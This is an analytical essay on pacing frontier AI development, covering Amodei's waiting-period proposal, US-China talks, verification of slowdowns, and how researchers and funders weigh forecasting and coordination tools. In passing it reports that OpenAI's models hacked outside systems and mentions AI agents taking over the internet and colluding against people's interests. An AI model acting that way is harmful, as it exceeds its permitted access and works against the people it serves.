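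The delay has much less effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group's median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, presumably because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate also covers only timing, and Anthropic wanted the time to make its model harder to steal, which may make the model safer even if it arrives almost as soon.

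Amodei's proposal for a *waiting period* would postpone more. During this period, a company could not use a new and much more capable model to improve its next ones. Anthropic is trying a short version as an experiment. Lifland's estimates assume that developers apply the rule throughout the period of rapid progress:

| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
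|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's experiment) | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days (Amodei's proposal for a law) | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The United States and China have set up a dialogue that covers how to test AI models before release, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it includes no commitment to slow development. Trump and Xi Jinping created this "Super Intelligence Dialogue" when they met in Washington in September, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. As of mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain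 Unclear*. In Shenzhen that month, the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Stated reasons and conduct

The reasons for not going further fall into four groups: nobody has found acceptable terms, others might cheat, some see less risk than others do, and some would rather win. Amodei has given reasons from all four groups.

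On terms, Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because of antitrust law. On cheating, he warns that it would be hard to verify whether authoritarian governments were complying. He also thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland disagrees because he expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress. Amodei's remaining reason, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, is the hardest to classify. A deal that reliably held both sides back would address his concern if he only fears what such a state would do with the technology, but it might not if he also wants the United States to stay ahead. He seems to have both motives, since he would keep American export controls in place during any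 talks with China.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it grew powerful enough to outweigh armies and industry.

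Anthropic's conduct partly supports what Amodei says. The company has brought in evaluators and accepted a delay, and according to a comment on StanislavKrym's post, it is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei made his proposal. The leading company gives up less than its rivals if everyone slows down equally, so the proposal suits Anthropic's interests as well as Amodei's stated fears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing, because its strategy is to raise the industry's standards by staying ahead. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

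Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who owns xAI's parent company, both responded favorably to the September essay, according to Karpf. Favorable responses don't explain why a company might refuse to slow down, so OpenAI's conduct is more informative. On the day of the Accord, OpenAI launched products that make AI more persistent and independent, as Basu (2026) recounts in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman also said OpenAI would delay going public until it could make safety decisions with confidence, though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. OpenAI could be a company that wants to win, but it could equally be one that would slow down only if its rivals did, because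 both kinds of company would behave the same way until their rivals slowed down.

The American government's stated reasons concern the size of the risk and the wish to win. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) adds that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. None of these reasons involves a fear that China would cheat. The government's conduct fits them well, since it has backed a voluntary accord at home and a dialogue abroad that does not limit the pace of development.

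The two reasons also depend on each other. Suppose a president cares only about winning, and puts his chance at 70% in an open race and 60% under a verified slowdown. He also thinks that racing carries a probability *d* of a disaster in which nobody wins, and that the slowdown would remove it. He prefers the slowdown if

0.7(1 − *d*) < 0.6

which is true once *d* exceeds about 14%. So a strong wish to win would not stop him from signing if he thought the danger was great enough.

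China's public statements give no clear reason for not slowing down. In September a government spokesperson said China was willing to continue official talks with the United States on AI (Beijing Review, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In November the foreign ministry called for international cooperation on governing AI (EconoTimes, *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue*). Xi has also said that AI must develop under human control. China has joined the dialogue and the alert channel, which required little of it, but it might well object to the terms of a slowdown. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. An equal pause would keep China in second place, and under his plan it would still be unable to buy the best American chips.

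| Reason for not going further | Who has given it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| No acceptable terms | Amodei, on agreements between companies | Legal permission; for China, perhaps better terms |
| Others would cheat | Amodei, on authoritarian governments | Verification |
| A lower estimate of the risk | Trump; Amodei, compared with those who want a pause | Evidence that they find convincing |
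| A preference for winning | Trump; in part Amodei | A deal that protects the lead, or a higher estimate of the risk |

### Asking two companies in private

An AI mediator might find a deal that companies are afraid to propose openly. In the simplest version, each of two companies tells the mediator in confidence whether it would pause for, say, six weeks if the other did. The mediator announces a match if both say yes. Otherwise it reports no deal and deletes the answers.

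If there is a match, each company learns that the other said yes. If there is no match, a company that said no learns nothing about its rival, but a company that said yes can work out that its rival said no. With two companies and one question, failed talks would therefore reveal who blocked them, which supporters of this kind of mediator hope to avoid.

Adding a third company would partly hide who refused. Suppose one willing company thinks each of the other two is equally likely to say yes or no, independently. If the mediator reports no deal, the chance that a particular one refused rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which still leaves the willing company unsure. More detailed offers would also help hide a refusal, because talks could then fail over conditions and not only because someone refused to pause. Repeated proposals would reveal more. If the longest pause a company would accept is a whole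 number of weeks from 1 to 16, a rival that keeps proposing different lengths can find the limit in four attempts.

The mediator also cannot tell whether a yes is sincere. A company that plans to cheat has good reason to say yes, since a match might persuade its rival to stop. Suppose a joint pause is worth 10 to an honest company, and pausing while its rival secretly carries on is worth −20. The honest company should pause only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose also that out of every ten possible rivals, four would say yes and mean it, four would say yes and cheat, and two would say no. A match then raises the chance of an honest partner from 40% to 50%, which is still below two-thirds.

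Embedded evaluators could change that result. If they caught a cheat early enough to reduce the loss from 20 to 5, the honest company would gain 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 on average by pausing. Some would-be cheats would presumably say no from the start, which would make a match more reliable. The mediator is therefore most useful when there is already a way to check the pause.

Even then, a mediator's value depends on how much the companies still have to learn about one another. If each secretly wanted to pause but wrongly thought the others did not, revealing that they agreed could quickly end the deadlock. But Altman and Musk have already responded favorably in public to the general idea of slowing down. The companies may still be hiding how long they would pause, which research they would exempt and which other companies would have to join. A mediator could help with those details. It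 could not make a joint pause legal, change a president's estimate of the risk, or give a company in second place a reason to stay there. If a company's agreement depended on China, the mediator would also need an answer from China.

### Is verification or willingness the obstacle?

If AI companies are only a few months apart, one that secretly kept working through a six-week pause could gain a large part of a typical lead. So even a company that sincerely wanted a joint slowdown would need a way to verify that the others were complying. Amodei made embedded evaluators his first step because he considers them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

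Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a slowdown that long would use up America's whole lead over China unless China slowed down too. Under a draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a coalition led by the two countries would restrict dangerous research and the scale of AI training. Verification is central to the agreement because the parties do not trust each other. Trump's wish to preserve American leadership need not rule out such a deal, since an equal and reliable slowdown would leave the lead roughly where it is. On this view, most of the parties would accept a slowdown if they could be sure everyone else was keeping to it.

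Those who think willingness is the obstacle can point out that the United States does not need to trust anyone abroad to regulate its own companies. It can inspect them and punish them for breaking the law, but it has chosen a voluntary accord. Domestic limits would not necessarily let China win the race. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that they would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. Mowshowitz thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

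The talks between the two governments also include no limit on development, so inspectors would have nothing to verify. Distrust alone doesn't explain this, since the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other deeply but agreed in 1987 to eliminate a whole class of missiles and let inspectors onto each other's bases. Large data centers are also hard to hide, so the two governments could start with a crude limit on new ones while researchers work on subtler checks. Amodei calls a full pause undesirable as well as infeasible. Perfect verification might make a pause feasible, but he would still have reasons to consider it undesirable.

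Willingness better explains the American government's position, because its stated reasons concern the risk and America's lead, and better inspections would not directly change its view of either. Verification and legal permission seem to matter more for the companies, at least for modest measures. The companies have agreed to outside auditors, and Anthropic has accepted a delay that could reduce its lead. There is too little public evidence to say which factor matters more for China.

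Some evidence also suggests that leaders act when they see greater danger. Amodei had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks from them. He changed his mind because of faster progress and the OpenAI incident, neither of which made commitments easier to verify. The Accord, too, followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. This supports the view that leaders' beliefs about risk matter, but real accidents changed those beliefs in large part. A forecast or briefing might have changed them much less.

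### Observations that would settle it

The most informative test is to make cheating on a slowdown agreement easy to detect and see who still refuses to join. The outside auditors that the Accord calls for will not be enough to detect cheating, because they check safety controls, and a company could pass every audit while developing AI as fast as it liked.

The test needs a limit on speed. For example, the American government could give the six companies legal permission to adopt a 60-day waiting period together, which would begin only if all of them signed. If they signed on those terms, the law had been the obstacle. If they signed only after the government added embedded evaluators at every company, the obstacle was probably distrust. A company that still refused would be objecting to the delay itself or worrying about Chinese competitors, and the government could find out which by asking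 whether it would sign if Chinese companies did. If the government would not make the offer, that would be evidence about its own willingness.

A similar test for the United States and China might be a 90-day halt to training runs above a certain size, with inspectors from both countries at the largest data centers. If China accepted the inspectors and the United States still refused, distrust would be a poor explanation for the refusal. The result would be harder to interpret if China accepted the halt but not the inspectors, because China might be planning to cheat or only protecting military secrets.

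Lifland wants the United States to move first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. A three-month pause would use up a quarter to half of a 6-to-12-month lead. If China slowed down in return, that would show that American reluctance had been a large part of the problem. If China kept going, it might have doubted that the pause was real, or it might have seen a chance to catch up.

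## How researchers rank the options

No government has yet made an offer that would show whether distrust or unwillingness is holding back a slowdown, so people deciding what to work on have had to guess. Most recommend work on both coordination tools and judgment, but they disagree about how much effort the two deserve compared with other work on AI risk.

### One case for both

In March 2025, Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought sorted useful AI applications by which step of dealing with a danger they help with. *Epistemic* applications, such as forecasting systems, help people see which dangers are coming. *Coordination-enabling* applications, such as automated negotiation, help them agree on a response. *Risk-targeted* applications help carry out the response, for instance by automating alignment research or by stopping people from making pandemic viruses.

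Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt back all three without ranking them. They suggest that perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) should focus on such applications now, but give no calculation for that figure. They think the right share could easily exceed half once the applications are a big deal. Part of their reasoning is that people can build tools in parallel, whereas political work often means competing for a few important ways to influence decisions. For example, a programmer can start on a forecasting tool without anyone's permission, but only a few people get to brief a president. To that extent, they favor building either kind of tool over working on leaders directly.

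80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a career profile that Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote in September 2025, covers much the same field more cautiously. 80,000 Hours rates the field "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities, and Qureshi hopes that a few hundred thoughtful and entrepreneurial people will enter it for now. She cautions that there are few jobs, that it is unclear which projects will help, and that some projects could do harm, but adds that Forethought is more optimistic and may be right. She also drew extensively on Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's article, so her support for the field is not independent of theirs.

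Neither piece addresses whether the next project should be a forecasting tool for leaders or a negotiation tool for rivals, and a direct comparison is hard to find elsewhere. Forethought published designs for both kinds of tool in 2026 but noted that it had not prioritized them. The nearest thing to a ranking is still Christiano's remark, in his exchange with Critch, that he would put more accurate beliefs ahead of better cooperation, though he was comparing broad goals rather than particular projects.

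### Why a few months could matter

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think a dedicated effort might bring the most obviously profitable applications forward by only weeks or months, and other valuable ones by many months or even years. They don't expect gains of decades. They argue that small gains can still matter a lot, because AI is advancing so quickly that a protective tool built a few months sooner may arrive before the danger it is meant for instead of after it.

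Suppose it will take 24 months to build an AI inspector that can verify a slowdown. The AI systems that would make a slowdown urgent are equally likely to arrive at any time between 18 and 30 months from now, so the inspector has a 50% chance of arriving first. A project that brings the inspector forward by three months raises that chance to 75%. If the dangerous systems were instead equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, the same project would add only 2.5 percentage points.

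A small speed-up doesn't help a tool that is very late. If governments need another year to test the inspector before they trust it, it is due in 36 months, after the danger period has begun. Finishing the engineering three months sooner would make no difference. Qureshi gives the example of mRNA vaccines. Researchers had proved the underlying technology in the mid-2000s, but COVID-19 vaccines that used it arrived only in late 2020, almost a year into the pandemic. If Amodei is right that AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, any tool that needs two years of work will come too late for that danger, however well it is funded.

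Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to society as a whole. Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob and Oly Sourbut describe several orders in which AI might change the world. In one, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough suddenly produces superintelligence, and institutions much like today's have to cope. In another, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, so they have better ways to respond when more powerful systems arrive. The three consider the first path unusually dangerous and would like to make the second more likely by speeding up development of the tools it depends on.

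They also think people today have a particular advantage in working on early changes. Later problems will attract more researchers and a huge amount of AI labor, but only people alive before the first big change can influence how it goes. But they acknowledge that some preparations for later dangers have to start early too.

None of this settles whether judgment or coordination should come first. The path the researchers call "epistemics first" includes new ways of coordinating. They also say they are more confident that the order of changes matters than they are in their tentative answers about what that order should be.

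### What the market will build anyway

Speeding up a project makes a difference only if nobody else would have done so. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden advised against building what others will build better. He thought a project could become irrelevant if its method relied on human cleverness and lost to one that used more computing power, or if a company with far more money did the same work. He would therefore leave industry to make AI agents that can handle longer tasks, and put effort into the automated forecasting questions described earlier.

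The rule counts against many negotiation tools, because companies already pay for them. It counts much less against an AI inspector for a treaty between rivals. The only likely buyers of an inspector are governments close to an agreement, and they would have to trust the same machine.

Commercial demand for work on judgment is just as mixed. Qureshi points out that financial traders will pay for good forecasts, but companies have much less commercial incentive to predict other things or to help people reason about ethics. Nobody earns much by predicting whether a rival government would honor a pause. Leaders may also be unwilling to pay for honest advice, since a firm that keeps telling a president he is wrong may lose the contract.

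A neglected tool is not automatically a good investment, because buyers may be missing for the same reason that users will be. Suppose a team can bring a commercial negotiation tool forward by two months, with an 80% chance that important rivals use it. The team could instead bring a treaty inspector forward by two years, with only a 10% chance of use. On average, the first project provides 1.6 months of earlier use and the second 2.4. The inspector remains the better choice as long as its chance of use is above about 7%. (This counts a month of each as equally valuable, which is generous to the commercial tool if the treaty is about AI.)

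Qureshi thinks that if the work is left to the market, good tools may arrive only after AI has matched human abilities, when it might be too late to avoid a catastrophe. She also takes seriously the worry that work on these tools could speed up dangerous AI. A system that is excellent at forecasting may also be better at making its own plans. She regards fact-checking as much safer to build than strategic planning or persuasion. By that standard, some negotiation tools look risky, since bargaining well takes some skill at persuasion.

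### When building is the easy part

The argument about buyers assumes that tools are expensive to build. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden questioned this in their April 2026 Forethought essay, *AI for AI for Epistemics*. They wrote that the quality of the underlying models had been the main limit on such tools two years earlier, but that by 2026 many useful tools were possible and hadn't been built, so development effort had become a bigger limit. As AI takes over that effort, they expect the limits to be computing power, trust and adoption, and the ability to check whether a tool's answers are true.

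They were writing only about epistemic tools. Much of their reasoning should also apply to bargaining software, but the remaining difficulties differ between kinds of work.

Another year of programming negotiation software could soon be worth very little. Developers can run simulated talks in which they know what each side wants, so they can score the results and let AI improve the software. Convincing two governments that a mediator favors neither of them will take longer. A team that wants its work to last might therefore settle small disputes in public, so that the mediator has a track record before anyone needs it for a large one.

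For verification, AI may write the inspector's code in a week, but people still have to make secure chips, install sensors and agree on which buildings the inspector may enter. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden recommend starting early on tasks that take human time, such as collecting data over several years, because more AI labor may not speed them up proportionally. Joint inspection trials between rival states seem to be a good example.

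On leaders' judgment, the researchers expect automated development to improve forecasting fairly easily, since people can eventually check forecasts against events. They suggest preparing models trained only on data from before a fixed past date, so that researchers can test forecasting methods on later events that the models don't know about. When advice can't be checked against events, people could pay human experts to judge it, but that becomes relatively more expensive as AI makes everything else cheaper.

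Institutional checks and public deliberation may become the scarcest of all. AI can write software to search a ministry's files, but it cannot pass the law that gives an auditor access to them or make a parliament act on the recommendations of a citizens' panel.

Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden propose that an organization with little money publicly test other people's tools. Testing could cost less than building rival tools and could give the makers a reason to be honest. They also want outsiders to be able to inspect how the tools work. Testing seems a better use of a small grant than building a slightly better mediator, as long as the makers allow the tests.

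Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden doubt that the risk of people continuing to trust a mediocre early tool is a reason to hold back, since some tool will be first anyway. If everyone who worries about misplaced trust stays out, the tools people trust early on will come from developers who worry less.

Raymond Douglas thinks a massive improvement in collective reasoning and coordination might deserve an even higher priority than technical alignment. In *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*, Douglas lists difficult adoption among the challenges for his proposal. A commenter's comparison with the internet suggests that even wide adoption might not be enough. Told in 1980 about the internet and the chatbots of 2025, the commenter would have expected the internet to do far more to help people make sensible decisions, but in practice it was not great at this.

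Douglas replied that his approach would be very hard, but not obviously harder than aligning powerful AI. He also thought that relatively few people would have to use the tools in the areas that need the most advanced AI, such as international coordination and oversight of AI laboratories. The internet comparison is therefore more worrying for tools that the whole public must adopt than for a mediator that only two delegations must adopt. But Douglas also thought adoption could be very difficult in some cases, including international coordination, and having few users helps little if one of them is a president who won't use the tool.

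### Commitments that wiser leaders could not undo

Research on conflict between AI systems gives a reason to start work on AI bargaining before leaders are ready to use it, even though adoption problems might suggest working on leaders first. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies such conflict, and the Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on cooperation among AI systems. Their work is better read as a warning against delay than as ranking work on leaders lower.

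The warning is based on the kind of early commitments that DiGiovanni modeled at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Suppose a government lets its AI bind itself never to accept less than 60% of some contested resource, and a rival's AI binds itself never to accept less than 50%. Two years later, both countries elect wiser leaders who would willingly split the resource evenly. But the commitments were credible only if later leaders couldn't cancel them at will, and in that case the new leaders can't agree to the even split. Research on which commitments AI systems should avoid is useful only if it reaches developers before the systems make those commitments.

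This case for urgency has the same form as the sequencing argument and also depends on dates that nobody knows. In DiGiovanni's account, AI systems may still have to develop ways to verify commitments. He also allows for *partial* commitments that leave most choices open. For example, a developer might publish a document requiring its AI to bargain by impartial rules, and let outsiders audit it. A company could begin work on that before leaders' judgment improves.

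DiGiovanni leaves developers' strategic choices out of his model, but his remedies depend on those choices because somebody at the company would have to approve each remedy. The research can therefore have an effect only if people at the company use some good judgment, though persuading a few engineers and executives to delay irreversible promises is probably easier than persuading two heads of state to compromise.

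Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt see a different danger in irreversibility. They warn that tools for making commitments could set off a race to threaten others, or let humanity lock in choices before it is wise enough to make them. The two warnings are compatible, and both are reasons to start research early into how AI commitments go wrong and not to rush to build tools that make commitments easier. A funder who wants to keep bargaining research a high priority should be clear about whether a grant would pay for that research or for building those tools.

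Bargaining research also covers failures not caused by stubborn leaders. Researchers who study groups of AI agents distinguish conflict from *miscoordination*, in which agents with compatible goals fail to work together, and from *collusion*, in which agents cooperate against other people's interests. Leaders with better judgment might prevent some of these failures, but they can't easily correct an interaction between machines that takes seconds.

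### Choosing which agreements to seek

So far, the main argument for improving judgment has been that leaders who see the danger would be readier to settle, as Finnveden argued about unforced errors. Better judgment also helps leaders choose which agreements to seek, even when they are already willing to settle.

Two governments might sign a ten-year treaty limiting the size of AI training runs, then learn that the worst danger comes from swarms of smaller models. Even if skilled AI negotiators had helped them reach the treaty quickly and excellent inspectors made sure both sides kept it, the treaty would not address that danger. Both governments might also have used up the political support they would need for another treaty.

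Choosing well can matter more than agreeing often, as an invented example shows. Suppose rivals reach ten agreements, and each good one is worth 10 and each bad one −8. If half are good, the total is 5 × 10 − 5 × 8 = 10. Coordination tools that double the number of agreements, with half still good, raise the total to 20. Better judgment that makes seven of the original ten good raises it to 7 × 10 − 3 × 8 = 46.

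| Share of agreements that are good | Value of 10 agreements | Value of 20 agreements |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −8 | −16 |
| 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 70% | 46 | 92 |
| 90% | 82 | 164 |

If only 40% of agreements are good, making more of them makes things worse. If 90% are good, doubling their number adds 82, while choosing perfectly would add 18. This argument for improving judgment is therefore strong when leaders are confused about the danger, and weak when everyone can see which deal is needed but nobody can arrange it. A reliable pause of a few months might be a deal that everyone can see is needed, since it would help against many different dangers. A permanent treaty on how to share power over AI is almost certainly a case where leaders' confusion is the problem.

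Better judgment could also be distributed unhelpfully. Another of Douglas's readers imagined a few factions in bitter conflict, each well coordinated and mostly well informed, but nearly all wrong about something crucial. Douglas also accepts that some disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Some people would knowingly accept a substantial risk from misaligned AI if it brought medical advances soon enough to save them or their families. A briefing on the risk would not change their minds, but a deal might, perhaps one that exempted medical research from a slowdown or gave it more money.

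### Complements, and the next hire

Many proponents would decline to choose because they think the two kinds of work help each other. Ammann explains how in *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, a 2026 essay she wrote with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. Good agreements need people who understand the world, know their own interests, can bargain efficiently and have reason to trust others to keep their word. Trustworthy sensors make information more reliable, and accurate information helps people work out what they want. People who know what they want can bargain faster, enforcement makes the resulting deals worth signing, and the gains from those deals can pay for better sensors.

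Forethought similarly presents its 2026 designs as a package in which better decisions and better coordination lead to more trust and less conflict. A reader of *AI for epistemics* described a similar relation within judgment, with good understanding being roughly the product of how hard people try to understand and how well they are able to. Even a superb forecasting tool therefore achieves almost nothing if a leader makes almost no effort to understand.

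Ammann's account assumes that rivals care mostly about how much they gain. She imagines that Alice starts with 2 units of wealth, Bob starts with 1, and both double every year. Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but he reaches each level just one year after she does. Bob may be content with that if the units are houses or medicines, but if they are military power, he may fear being a year behind, and easier bargaining won't make him more willing to accept it.

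Even if she is right that the layers support each other, it doesn't follow that every funder should support all of them. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is judgment multiplied by coordination, and each is now 0.3, so the chance is 0.09. A researcher can add 0.1 to one of them, or 0.05 to each. Working on one gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, and working on both gives 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, only slightly better. If splitting time between them reduces the researcher's total output by more than about 7%, the researcher should pick one.

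The same formula matters much more for the field as a whole. If the field splits 1 unit of progress evenly between the two, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a split of 0.9 and 0.1 gives only 0.09. Complementarity is therefore a good reason for the field to continue both kinds of work, but a poor reason for each person or foundation to do both. It also doesn't require the field to split its money evenly, because a million dollars may buy much more progress on one than on the other.

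The best next hire or grant depends on what others are already doing. If a group has nine engineers building a confidential mediator and nobody who has worked with diplomats, the tenth person should probably be a former diplomat. A foundation that already pays for several forecasting tools might learn more from a trial in a government office than from another tool. But neither should fill a gap just because it exists. If the government has made clear that it won't use any such tool, a tenth engineer building something for companies may do more good than a former diplomat.

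The main positions are easiest to compare beside the premise that each depends on:

| Who | What they would prioritize | Premise that drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, for Forethought | Epistemic, coordination and risk-targeted tools, unranked, with about 30% of the field | Small speed-ups can put protective tools ahead of dangers |
| Qureshi, for 80,000 Hours | Judgment and coordination tools, unranked, with a few hundred people | The tools could help a great deal, but the field is immature |
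| Finnveden, for Forethought | AI that improves judgment, where industry won't do it better | Powerful people would avoid most disasters if they saw them coming |
| Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden, for Forethought | Demand for epistemic tools, trust in them and ways to check them | AI will make the tools themselves easy to build |
| Douglas, in *‘AI for societal uplift’ as a path to victory* | Collective reasoning and coordination, possibly above technical alignment | A capable enough society could remove most of the risks it creates |
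| Ammann | Information, deliberation, bargaining and assurance together | Each makes the others more useful |
| DiGiovanni | Understanding AI commitments, with no ranking against work on leaders | Early commitments can lock in incompatible demands |
| Christiano, with Critch's agreement | More accurate beliefs ahead of better cooperation | Accurate beliefs help with future problems without hastening them as much |

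## What funders have chosen to support

Unlike researchers, who can recommend both kinds of work, funders must choose how to divide a limited budget between them. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of AI safety, closed its fund for forecasting. Less than three months later, five organizations offered up to $10 million for research on how AI agents interact. Both events have plausible explanations other than a shift in funding from judgment to coordination.

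### The end of a forecasting fund

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gets most of its money from the foundation Good Ventures. In December 2025 it announced in its newsletter a call for projects that use AI to improve forecasting and reasoning. In its *Request for Proposals*, it planned grants totaling $8–10 million, typically $100,000 to $1 million each for six months to two years. Lukas Finnveden contributed substantially to the text, which resembles his argument about unforced errors, with the added point that leaders may have to decide under time pressure.

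The forecasting half of the call covered systems that answer forecasting questions, break vague questions into checkable ones, or explain a forecast to the person who has to act on it. The other half, on "sound reasoning", covered fact-checking tools and tests of whether AI models flatter their users. Coefficient Giving expected AI companies to fix glaring errors, such as invented court cases, because those hurt sales, but it did not expect them to fix mild flattery. It also considered whether the grants might speed up dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits outweighed this risk because the sums were small and the work was far from core model development.

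Uptake was already a concern. Applicants could strengthen their case by showing that important decision-makers had worked with them or wanted the tool.

Applications closed on February 6, 2026. On February 25, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than it had planned. The fund became inactive on March 30, though "key" forecasting grants continue through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

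Neither announcement gives a reason. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), published between the two dates, does not mention the closure.

A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The organization also kept some interest in judgment. In March, CSDE's *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from a research center at the University of Washington, still listed forecasting and AI for epistemics among the subjects of another of the organization's funding calls.

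A shortage of staff time is a more plausible explanation. The chief executive's letter describes grantmakers' time as scarce, and a member of Coefficient Giving's staff wrote in a May post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in grants in the first year. If a grantmaker could investigate 20 grants a year at an average of $450,000 each, which is typical of the forecasting call, the total would be $9 million. If money is plentiful and staff are not, each dollar spent on forecasting would have to do more than three times as much good as a dollar spent elsewhere to justify the same person's time. The staff member also wrote that Coefficient Giving had closed one call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time creating new organizations, but did not say that the Forecasting Fund closed for the same reason.

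Coefficient Giving may also have been disappointed with what forecasting had achieved. Some of its supporters certainly were.

### Whether forecasts had changed decisions

After the fund closed, a critic argued that donors should stop funding forecasting altogether. The argument appeared on a forum for *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its time and money. The critic had been the top-ranked forecaster on the betting site Manifold for about a year, so they would have gained status if people thought forecasting was useful.

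The critic estimated that donors connected with the movement had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. The money had paid for platforms, tournaments, research and a programming language, but the critic saw almost no case in which a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision. Other charitable work had measurable results, such as hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 deaths from malaria prevented. The critic also thought that if forecasts were useful, more of the money would have gone to teams answering important questions and less to new platforms for asking them. In the critic's view, forecasting survived because people in the movement enjoyed it as a game and mistook it for useful work.

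The head of the Forecasting Research Institute disclosed the conflict of interest and replied that much of the evidence was confidential. The institute had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards and advised senior American national security officials. It could not publish most of the details but had shown them to its funders.

In one public example, the institute ran a tournament in which forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach the top scores on most existing benchmarks. Progress on those benchmarks also turned out to have little to do with why people disagreed about AI's effects. According to the institute, Coefficient Giving said these findings contributed to its decision to invite proposals for better benchmarks.

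This shows a forecast influencing a decision, but Coefficient Giving was an unusually receptive audience because it already used forecasts to test its own grantmakers' judgment. A president who expects to win a race would be harder to persuade. The institute's other public examples were mostly citations in newspapers and policy reports, which show that people noticed the forecasts but not that they did anything differently.

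Influence could also be harmful. Another participant pointed out that the experienced forecasters in the same tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI at only about 1%. Someone who thinks that figure is far too low would expect it to make safety policies worse. The institute's head replied that its work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which forecasters and specialists tended to agree. He also admitted that forecasters' record on AI progress was disappointing and that the effect of forecasting research was far from what he had long hoped.

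A participant who works on a site that collects predictions of social science results suggested estimating the value of forecasts from the budgets they influence. She was confident that organizations and governments spending over $100 billion a year were interested in forecasts, but thought the vast majority would do nothing substantive with them. If forecasts inform 1% of that spending and make it 1% more effective, the gain is $10 million a year, less than the tens of millions that, by the critic's account, donors spend on forecasting each year. If forecasts inform 10%, with the same improvement, the gain is $100 million. Nobody has measured either percentage. She knew of no randomized trial of this, though she was working on one.

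The critic is right that $100 million should have produced more public evidence, especially after the experiments in which officials believed research results but their offices did not act on them. But counting visible successes favors work whose results are easy to count. An AI system built to inspect compliance with a treaty would do even worse by that standard if nobody had signed the treaty. Several participants, including the institute's head, agreed that the fairer comparison is with other work on AI risk. That comparison is harder because little of that work has public proof of its effect either.

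The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, a small nonprofit that made software for estimates and forecasts, stopped most of its work later in 2026. It will keep its main tools, Guesstimate and Squiggle, running but will not develop new software or do new research. The founder had accepted an AI safety job at Google DeepMind, expecting to do more good there. The founder also mentioned limited computing budgets and the possibility that powerful AI would arrive soon. Raising money had been hard even though the institute usually asked for much less than $1 million a year. Two funders interested in this kind of work, the FTX Future Fund and Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, had closed fairly quickly.

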